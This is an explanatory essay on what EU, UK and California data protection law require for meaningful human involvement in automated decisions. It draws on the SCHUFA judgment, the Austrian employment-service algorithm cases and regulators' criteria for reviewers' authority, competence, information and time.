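# Meaningful human involvement in automated decisions: what data protection law requires and whether it can be tested

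## The rule on solely automated decisions and its terms

Data protection law governs how organisations collect and use information about identifiable people. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, it includes a special rule for serious decisions made about someone by computer with no real human involvement, such as a bank refusing a loan or a public authority stopping a benefit. The EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The UK kept that article when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D. Both versions give their special protection only against decisions that are "solely" automated, so whether a person gets that protection depends largely on what a human did before the decision took effect.

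Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan, and the bank's software scores her application and recommends refusal. She could get the same refusal letter in any of three ways. The software might send it seconds later, without any employee seeing the application. The bank might pass the recommendation to a clerk who has several hundred to clear that day and clicks "approve" on every one. Or a loan officer might open the file, notice that the score counts a debt the woman has already repaid, check her income and outgoings, and refuse anyway because she could not afford the repayments.

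The legal condition has to distinguish decisions made by software alone from those made by the officer. European regulators treat the clerk's decisions like those made by software alone. In *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, gave the example of an online loan. The special rule applies if an algorithm decides the application and the applicant receives the result "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human". It still applies if an employee routinely uses machine-made profiles "without any actual influence on the result". The European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, endorsed these guidelines at its first plenary meeting, according to its *Automated decision-making and profiling*.

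### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article first reached the EU's highest court in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, as Biber notes in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024). In that judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read the provision as applying only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

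The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, relying on recital 71 of the regulation's explanatory preamble, under which a decision "may include a measure". It treated SCHUFA's credit score as itself a decision because the banks relied on it so heavily.

The judgment covers "solely" in much less detail, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and it leaves the clerk's case open. The Working Party's guidelines do address that case, though they do not bind a court. Under them, human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Such decisions often involve profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or likely behaviour, but the rule also applies without it. The Working Party's example is a speeding fine that a system issues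 purely on camera evidence, which is an automated decision even though the system has evaluated nothing about the driver.

A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party lists the cancellation of a contract, the denial of a housing benefit and refused entry to a country. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, and the guidelines offer examples more than a test, including decisions on credit, access to health services, jobs and university places. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect. But the same advertisement can affect some people more than others, and the Working Party gives the example of someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing offers of high-interest loans. Our applicant's case clearly qualifies, since recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

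The Court held that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle", which a controller can breach even if nobody has invoked it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed and is legally responsible for that processing, which here is the bank. The Court rejected the reading, suggested by the word "right", that the provision has no effect until the applicant objects. A bank therefore needs a justification before it starts letting software refuse loans. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that most legal scholars had already interpreted Article 22(1) as a prohibition, though some disagreed.

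Article 22(2) of the GDPR sets out three exceptions to the rule on solely automated decisions. They apply when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party read "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception does not apply if the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to do the initial screening. As an example of authorisation by law, recital 71 mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion.

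Where the bank relies on the exception for contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures", and Lazcoz and de Hert criticised it for not naming any. The Court has since read the article together with recital 71 and held that such a law must provide at least the same three rights. Under Article 22(4), a solely automated decision may use special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and again with safeguards.

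### Where the rule came from

France restricted automated decisions forty years before the GDPR began to apply, in its law on computing, files and freedoms of 6 January 1978. Article 2, in the text that the French Sénat passed, barred courts from basing any decision that assessed human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of this kind could use such processing but not as their only basis, a qualification that survives in the GDPR's word "solely".

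The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. A later French government bill before the Assemblée nationale claimed that France had largely inspired the Directive as a whole. Lazcoz and de Hert describe Article 15 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented", and in 2022 they thought Article 22 was going the same way. The Court's judgment a year later suggests they were too pessimistic on at least one point, because it read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies whether or not individuals know about it and complain. Whether controllers can circumvent the prohibition depends mostly on how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside it.

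The GDPR also changed the threshold for effects. The Directive covered decisions that "significantly" affect a person. The GDPR changed the wording to "similarly significantly", from which the Working Party inferred that the effect must be comparable in weight to a legal one.

### The UK's replacement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, rewrote the rule for the UK. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into UK statute a test that EU regulators had set out in guidance. The Act does not define what makes involvement meaningful, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can also make regulations, if both Houses of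 Parliament approve, declaring that a given kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could settle the clerk's case either way without a new Act.

The larger change is in what follows from the definition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has described it as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in words that Inside Privacy quotes. A UK bank that lets software refuse loans no longer has to fit within contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. It needs an ordinary lawful basis for processing the data, as it would for anything else, and it must provide the four safeguards in Article 22C:

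- information about the decision
- a way to make representations about it
- human intervention
- a way to contest it

The new articles do not apply to decisions made before they took effect, as Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), so a refusal from January 2026 still falls under the old Article 22.

Two restrictions on solely automated significant decisions remain. Article 22B prohibits them when they rest even partly on special categories of data, unless the individual has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Controllers also may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests" to take these decisions. This new lawful basis covers purposes that Parliament has approved in advance and does not require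 the usual balancing against the individual's interests.

The same Act has a different test for the intelligence services. Police and other law enforcement bodies work under provisions in the *Data Protection Act 2018* that use the same phrase, "meaningful human involvement". For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The clerk has such an opportunity with every click, even if no one ever uses it to reject a decision. A process that would probably count as solely automated in a bank would therefore not count as entirely automated in an intelligence agency.

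The ICO has not finalised its interpretation of the general test. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). As of 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on artificial intelligence and automated decision-making (ADM) as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026). The draft is good evidence of what the regulator expects, but controllers cannot yet treat it as settled. There are also proposals in the EU to reform Article 22.

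### Involvement, intervention and oversight

The sources do not consistently distinguish between human involvement, intervention and oversight. Recital 71 describes recruitment "without any human intervention", meaning that nobody took part in the decision, and a few lines later gives people the right "to obtain human intervention", meaning a review afterwards. The Working Party, discussing involvement, wrote that "oversight of the decision" must be meaningful. The three terms are easiest to tell apart by when the human acts.

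| Term | When it happens | Who sets it in motion | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Before the decision takes effect | The controller | Settles whether the decision is solely automated |
| Human intervention | After a solely automated decision | The person affected, by asking for it | Gives that person a review that can change the result |
| Human oversight | While the system is in use | The organisations that build and run the system, under the EU AI Act | Keeps the system's working under supervision, with or without a person in each decision |

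A loan officer who studies an application before the bank decides on it is involved in the decision. If software refuses the application and the applicant then asks for a person to look at it, the employee who reopens the case is intervening. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO warns controllers not to confuse the two, although it expects much the same of the person in each role: training, access to the relevant data, and authority to change the result. The bank must offer intervention as a safeguard because its refusals are solely automated, and a good appeals process does not make them human decisions.

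A team at the bank might check a sample of refusals every Friday to see whether the scoring has drifted. This may be sensible oversight, but it is not involvement, as the ICO expressly says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), because no one reviews most applicants' decisions. It is not intervention either, because no applicant asked for it. Designing the system also doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies for a loan.

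One UK provision does not fit neatly into these categories. A police force may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The human involvement comes after the decision, as in intervention, but the person affected has not requested it and may not know that it happened.

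### What depends on the threshold

If the bank can show that its officer was meaningfully involved, Article 22 does not apply in the EU and the Article 22C safeguards do not apply in the UK. The applicant then has no right under these provisions to have a human look at the decision again, or to contest it. She may also lose the right to an explanation. The GDPR requires controllers to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions "at least" when Article 22 covers them, but does not guarantee it for other decisions. According to a commentary published by Chambers, the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025 that this requirement entitles people to a genuine explanation of the logic and the result.

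The rest of data protection law still applies. The bank needs a lawful basis and must process her data fairly, transparently and accurately. The Working Party stressed that these duties cover all profiling, including profiles that merely support a human decision. She can obtain her score and the data that went into it, and she can have errors in either corrected, including the record of the debt she had already repaid. If the processing is likely to create a high risk for individuals, the bank must carry out a formal impact assessment. The Working Party wanted that assessment to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

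There is a case for limiting the safeguards to solely automated decisions, because someone whose file a competent officer has already weighed has less need of a right to demand human intervention. But the safeguards also let people give their side, and an officer can study a file carefully without ever hearing from the applicant.

The line between solely automated decisions and those involving a human also gives organisations a reason to describe their systems as decision support. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making (ADM) in 2024. The ICO adds that many organisations label their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead, and infers that true ADM is rare because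 many systems retain some human involvement. That inference is generous, because the figures come from the organisations' own descriptions. A bank whose staff merely approve the system's output would say that a human decides, as would a bank whose staff properly review each case. Among businesses that use AI, 84% say they check its outputs but only 67% report significant checking, and these figures are also self-reported.

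The same organisation can make some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not. In its March 2026 report on recruitment, the ICO describes hiring processes in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low score. The decision to hire had meaningful human involvement, but the rejection may have had none, even though the rejected candidate has more reason to want the safeguards. The rejected candidate will also struggle to find out whether a human was meaningfully involved. Lazcoz and de Hert observe that when human involvement keeps a decision outside Article 22, no individual right gives the person affected access to that human or to information about them.

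## Which step counts as the decision

Whether a human took part in a decision about a job candidate or loan applicant depends on which step counts as the decision. Suppose that a credit agency calculates a loan applicant's score, the bank's software drops every applicant below a cut-off, a second program recommends an interest rate for the rest, and an officer signs off the remaining files. The officer takes part in the decision if the bank makes it at sign-off, but no human does if it is made when the agency produces the score or when the software applies the cut-off. The officer never sees the files of applicants below the cut-off, so his review cannot affect them.

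Anyone applying Article 22 of the GDPR or the UK's Article 22A has to first identify the decision, but neither text gives a method for doing so. The leading EU authority on this point is the 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, by assuming that they will behave as people with similar characteristics have behaved. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the proceedings as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information, while its customers made the actual decisions.

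OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it.

The Wiesbaden court worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of an automated decision to OQ, because it would not have taken one. The lender might owe her that explanation but could not give it, since SCHUFA had never told the lender how the score worked. The Court of Justice shared this concern and also saw a risk of circumvention. If the score were only a "preparatory act", the scoring would escape the prohibition, the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data, even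 though it had in practice determined what happened to the applicant.

The Court therefore held that when a score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is "in itself" a decision under Article 22(1). In assessing the effect on the applicant, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". A bank employee who handles the application afterwards cannot take part in that decision, because SCHUFA has already made it.

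The judgment left open whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German provision on credit scoring authorises the scoring with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulates the use of a score and not its production.

### Two readings of "draws strongly"

The English version of the judgment describes the lender as drawing "strongly" on the score and the score as playing a "determining" role. An officer can draw strongly on a score without it determining his decision, for example if he gives it great weight but still checks the applicant's income and sometimes goes against the score. The German version doesn't resolve this difference, because it uses *maßgeblich* in both places, which can mean either "decisive" or "significant".

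On a narrow reading, a score is a decision only if it practically settles the outcome. The facts of the case fit this reading well. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, so the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. A narrow reader could also confine the judgment to cases where separate companies produce and use the score, since the information gap arises between them. A bank that calculates its own scores knows how they work and can explain them.

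On a broad reading, a score is a decision whenever it heavily influences what someone does next, even inside a single organisation. The Court's wide concept of a decision supports this reading. So does its concern about circumvention, because a bank could divide the calculation and the decision between two departments as easily as between two organisations.

The main objection to the broad reading is that it would turn most decision support into automated decision-making. If the output itself is the decision, the word "solely" excludes almost nothing, because software produces nearly every output without human help, and nothing a reviewer does later can change that. Organisations also pay for these systems so that their staff will give weight to the outputs. Even if the loan officer studied the whole file and refused for his own reasons, the output he received might therefore count as a prohibited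 decision. Martinović writes in the abstract of an article on the judgment's implications for labour law that many have praised the ruling as a landmark, while others have criticised it for "creating systemic fissures in the GDPR framework".

The objection has little force against the narrow reading, because under that reading the Court's test and the older one in the regulators' guidelines mostly give the same answer. A clerk who approves everything has no actual influence on the result, so the score must be determining it. The two tests give different answers when the score and the reviewer both have real influence. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how willing courts are to call a score decisive in those mixed cases, and the Austrian courts have ruled on one.

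### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a statistical model of jobseekers' prospects in 2016. The model, known as AMAS, calculated the probability that a person would work a certain number of days within a certain period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, caring duties and the regional labour market. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS meant to concentrate support on the middle group. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and have the last word on the grouping. The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for its advisers from January 2021.

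The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020 because the AMS lacked a legal basis for the processing and because of Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But consultations had become shorter, and it argued that advisers might routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban four months later. In the court's view, Article 22 covered only decisions taken without any human intervention, and the system's lawfulness did not depend on whether advisers would actually follow the guidelines.

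Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, set aside the lower court's ruling on AMAS in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It reasoned that AMAS could fall under Article 22 even though advisers made the final decision, because the lender in SCHUFA had also made the final decision. The lower court had found that guidelines and training would stop advisers from adopting the result unquestioningly. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that this might show advisers would not sort people solely by the score, but that the score could still be decisive.

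This is close to the broad reading. The AMS both calculated the score and employed the advisers, so there was no second company and no information gap of the kind that had troubled the Court of Justice in SCHUFA. The Austrian judges applied that judgment without discussing the difference. They also accepted that a score can be decisive even when a human adds something to it. They sent the case back without deciding whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had not established what else advisers would take into account or how much weight they would give it. These findings mattered because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the employment service's governing statute that would authorise an automated decision of this kind.

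On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* quotes its conclusion that the advisers' part in the process was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The court gave several reasons:

- An adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing her prospects.
- Advisers could correct the calculated value, and in some cases had to. The system could not then overwrite the correction.
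- They could see an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.
- Their training covered factors that the model left out, such as motivation, debt and housing.
- The AMS monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if someone was simply accepting the results.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court answered that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions. This is the weakest part of the ruling, at least as PPC Land reports it. Most of the court's reasons concern what advisers could do and what the AMS had told them to do. A pilot had begun at the end of 2018, and figures on how often advisers changed a classification would have been better evidence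 than the guidelines. Any such figures were probably deleted. The head of the AMS told VOL.AT that the ban had forced the service to delete everything connected with AMAS in the autumn of 2020, and he ruled out reviving the system. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

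In June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set a further limit on SCHUFA in Austria. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score, and a lower court thought he could claim an explanation of the logic behind it because such scores are generally a decisive factor in whether customers may pay by instalments or on invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed. It held that the lower court first had to find that someone had taken a concrete decision about him and that the score had strongly influenced it. This makes it hard to treat every score in a database as an automated decision, but it also brings back some of the difficulty that OQ faced, since a customer may need the explanation to discover what role the score played.

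The Austrian authority has found it easier to decide cases where no human is involved between the score and the refusal. In September 2025 it held that the credit agency KSV1870 had taken prohibited decisions by scoring consumers for an energy supplier that automatically rejected an applicant, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The outcome would be the same on either reading of SCHUFA.

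So SCHUFA seems to bring less decision support within the rules on automated decisions than was feared, at least in Austria. Even a court that started from something close to the broad reading asked for findings about how staff would use the score, and the AMS won on those findings. But controllers can no longer rely simply on the fact that a human signs at the end. An organisation that relies on its reviewers now needs to be able to show how much the output influences them. The AMS needed five years of litigation to do this, and by then the system no longer existed.

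### People removed before anyone looks

The SCHUFA test depends on how a lender generally treats a low score. That is not always enough, because one process can treat people very differently. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examined processes that combine manual and automated stages and identified five difficulties in applying Article 22 to them.

In selective automation, an organisation has adequate human input in general but none for some of the people it decides about. For example, an employer's software might score 1,000 applicants and reject 800, after which a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 files. The employer can truthfully say that its hiring process includes careful human review, even though no human considered the 800 applicants the software rejected.

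It is also unclear which step in such a process is the decision, and whether a step is significant because of the effects it could have or only because of the effects it does have. The employer's filter rejects 800 applicants and passes the other 200 to the recruiter. If only actual effects count, the filter makes a significant decision about the 800 and takes a preliminary step with the 200, and the employer cannot know who is in which group until the software has run. If potential effects count, the filter makes a significant decision about all 1,000, including the people who later get the job.

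The remaining difficulties concern the steps before the final one. An early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human is involved, as when a program sets the range of interest rates and the loan officer can only choose within it. A regulator who concentrates on the final step may also overlook earlier ones that mattered more. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. SCHUFA, two years later, partly supported their doubt, because it showed that a court can consider earlier steps but left open how far back it can look and for whom.

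UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after the UK left the EU. The UK regulator, the ICO, instead addresses selective automation by asking whether there was meaningful human involvement for each person. Its evidence comes from its March 2026 report on hiring, *Recruitment rewired*, for which it spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed they were using their tools as decision support. They typically required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who would go through to the next stage. The ICO nevertheless concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

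The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to review the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. In one of its case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and also gives the manager their full answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, despite the manager's training and access to the answers. The AMS's training and guidelines resembled this manager's, which is a reason for caution about a ruling that gave them so much weight.

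The study is limited as evidence. The employers volunteered, and the ICO was not conducting an audit or investigation. The study examined how organisations had set up their processes and, according to the ICO's *Key findings*, did not cover outcomes for candidates. The published findings use words like "many" and "frequently" without counts, so readers cannot work out what share of employers, or of rejections, had the problem. Employers with something to hide were probably less likely to volunteer, so the true picture may be worse, but this is a guess. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

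Employers can comply either by ensuring meaningful human involvement for every candidate at every stage, or by accepting that some of their decisions are solely automated and providing the statutory safeguards. Few employers in the study had those safeguards in place, because they did not think the rules applied to them. Many did have ordinary procedures that let candidates contest a rejection and reach a human, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

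Employers often open with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, and software removes anyone who gives the wrong answer. In the ICO's view the result is not a decision, because the software enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate or analyse anything about the candidate. This is partly reasonable, since a human could not lawfully hire someone without the right to work either. But it is hard to reconcile with the EU regulators' example of the speeding fine, where the system evaluates nothing either, or with the ICO's own *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, which lists rejecting a candidate among recruitment decisions. A required qualification is often a matter of the employer's judgment, and an applicant with an equivalent foreign diploma may honestly answer no. The software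 then rejects her without anyone having seen her application, and the ICO does not count this as a decision.

Employers bought the software to avoid reading every application, which conflicts with requiring human involvement in the case of each applicant who gets past those questions. The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 800 hours. A company in that position will be tempted to spend only a few seconds on most of the low-scoring applications and count that as a review.

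## What regulators require of a human reviewer

Regulators in the EU, the UK and California have published criteria for judging whether a human reviewer's involvement in an automated decision is meaningful. Between them, they set six conditions. The reviewer must act before the decision takes effect, have authority to change it, understand the system's output, look at information beyond that output, have enough time, and be able to disagree without repercussions. Spain's criteria cover all six but are only guidance.

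### The texts and their legal force

In the EU, the common starting point is still the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, in the version adopted in February 2018. National authorities have since added detail. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), assesses reviewers by their authority, training, independence and means. As a website post, it has less formal weight than the guidelines it builds on.

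The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted the public before it settled its criteria. Its draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on guidelines, scientific literature, a few court decisions and its staff's experience. Some respondents asked whether the final version would have regulatory force or be only advisory, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. The authority published it as guidance on 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Controllers would still be unwise to ignore it, because the authority has since cited it in a supervisory letter about automated risk selection, the *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*.

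The authorities that write this guidance also enforce the rule. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

Two of the texts are binding law. The first, Article 22A in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*, sets the test of meaningful human involvement but leaves the criteria to others. The second is a set of regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which the state's privacy agency (CPPA) adopted in July 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). These regulations apply when a business uses technology to make a significant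 decision "without human involvement" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). According to the National Law Review, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

| Text | Force | Operative words | Must the reviewer look beyond the system's data? |
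|---|---|---|---|
| Working Party guidelines, 2018 | Guidance | "authority and competence to change the decision" | Yes, at "all the relevant data" |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Binding | "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Left open |
| ICO draft, March 2026 | Draft guidance | "discretion and authority to alter the decision" | Not expressly |
| AEPD criteria | Guidance | authority "to alter the outcome"; "the necessary time" | Yes, where the reviewer thinks it necessary |
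| Dutch guidance, July 2025 | Guidance | "all relevant factors beyond algorithmic inputs", in Digital Policy Alert's summary | Yes |
| California regulations | Binding | "review and analyze the output"; "authority to make or change the decision" | Yes, at any other relevant information |

### Acting before the decision takes effect

The ICO's draft requires the human to be involved before the controller applies the decision to anyone, and while the recommendation can still change. Appeals and later checks therefore do not meet the requirement. Neither does input that comes too early, such as an employee typing an applicant's details into a system that then makes the decision alone.

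A decision may take effect too quickly for a reviewer to step in. The AEPD gives the example of someone trying to board a flight. Even with a fully trained employee at the gate, an airline could fail to meet the condition that a reviewer be able to intervene in time.

The ICO treats freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as a potentially significant decision. Suppose a bank's software holds one suspicious payment for ten minutes while an analyst decides whether to freeze the account. This narrowly qualifies as meaningful human involvement, because the customer has had to wait but can still use her account. If the software freezes the account immediately and the analyst reviews it ten minutes later, the process narrowly fails, even if the analyst lifts half the freezes, because a customer may already have been unable to pay for petrol.

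In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised the government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checking. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) accepted automated selection if a meaningful human assessment follows it. The authority's later supervisory letter adds that the public body must investigate and address the risk of discrimination, and keep checking for it. On this approach, software may flag a return for an inspector, but if the flag also stops the person's benefit payments, the inspector's assessment comes too late.

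### Authority to change it

A person who only passes on or carries out a result does not count as a human reviewer. The AEPD describes an inmate who applies for parole and whose file contains an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. The prison officer handling the case cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision that follows from it, so only the judge could provide the human involvement.

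Partial authority is harder to classify. A bank might let its loan officers correct wrong data and rerun the score, but require them to accept the result. An officer could then help an applicant whose repaid debt was still counted against her, but not one whose data are accurate and whose low score reflects a year of illness that is now over. Because the officer has no say in the judgment itself, his involvement narrowly fails to qualify as meaningful. California's wording supports this conclusion, since it requires that reviewers have authority to change the decision based on their own analysis.

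If the bank lets the reviewer depart from the score for any reason he is willing to write down, he meets the authority requirement. The nuisance of writing reasons might make him override the score less often, but he still makes the decision.

### Competence to understand the output

The ICO expects more understanding than California does. Its draft calls for reviewers trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", whereas California requires reviewers to know how to interpret and use the output. The difference matters for complex models, because if nobody can follow a system's logic, training will not produce a reviewer who fully meets the ICO's expectations. Respondents to the Dutch consultation described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow and so not transparent enough for the people assessing their results, PPC Land reports.

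The ICO may have meant something less strict, since it would be odd if that requirement excluded every complex model. A loan officer might know the main factors behind a score, roughly how many applicants with that score miss payments, and that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country. She could not explain how the model weighs one factor against another, but she would meet California's standard and probably narrowly meet the UK's, because she can tell when to doubt the score. A colleague who knows only that scores below 600 appear in red and that red means refuse would meet neither standard, because he can read the output but cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong.

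Reviewers also need to know the subject. In the AEPD's view, only a health professional in the relevant specialty can make an informed challenge to an automated diagnosis, so a day's training on the software would not qualify anyone else.

### Information beyond the output

Regulators disagree most clearly about whether the reviewer has to consider evidence that the system did not use. The Working Party thought so, and its example of a decision that is not solely automated is one where a person reviews a recommendation and "takes account of other factors". The Spanish authority includes any data that the system left out and the reviewer considers necessary, and the Dutch guidance also covers information beyond the algorithm's inputs. California requires the reviewer to analyze the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision".

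In its narrower draft, the ICO asks the reviewer to take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", which, read literally, means the information the system already had. This would not help the loan applicant who had repaid her debt. A reviewer who checked the data behind her score would find the debt still listed and might conclude that the score was right. He would need to see her bank statements or talk to her to find out that it was wrong.

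The ICO does not forbid reviewers from looking further, and it describes its criteria as non-exhaustive. In its recruitment report's example of a hiring process that passes, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and also has access to CVs. But in the draft, the ICO also counts a less demanding review as meaningful human involvement. In that example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources (HR) manager reviews the data and issues a warning.

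Suppose the manager reads the clock times, confirms that the employee arrived late on five mornings, and issues a warning without looking at anything else. He narrowly meets the ICO's standard but narrowly fails the Working Party's, because the rota might show that she had agreed a later start. If he also checks the rota and finds no such agreement before issuing the warning, he meets every regulator's standard. He meets none of them if he sees only a message recommending a warning and confirms it.

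The Working Party's wording offers better protection than the ICO's. The errors a reviewer is there to catch include those caused by missing data, and a reviewer can rarely know that nothing is missing without looking. The ICO's wording does avoid wasting time on a search when a system already holds everything relevant, as some do.

### Enough time

Neither the ICO's five criteria nor California's three include time, but the AEPD requires that reviewers have enough time for each decision they are responsible for. Its example is an employee who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day with no other duties. The employee could not do this even with full authority, excellent training and every document she needed.

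No regulator has set a minimum review time, and a general one would make little sense because a two-page file takes less reading than a medical history. The average time per file matters less than whether the reviewer can spend longer on a difficult one. Suppose two banks each give an officer 225 short files to clear in seven and a half hours, an average of two minutes per file. At the first bank, the officer can spend fifteen minutes on a puzzling application and leave the remaining files for the next day without missing a target. Her review might just meet the requirement for meaningful involvement if most of the files really are simple. At the second, the software closes each file after two minutes and applies its own recommendation, so the officer's involvement is not meaningful for the difficult files, which most need a human.

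Time matters even when a regulator's list omits it. A reviewer who lacks the time to read a file cannot review and analyse it, as California requires. But a controller using the ICO's five criteria as a checklist could tick them all without asking how many decisions each reviewer makes in a day.

### Freedom from penalty for disagreeing

In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers must have authority to override the system and must be confident that nobody will penalise them for using it (quoted in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Neither the five criteria in the 2026 draft nor California's criteria include the requirement about penalties.

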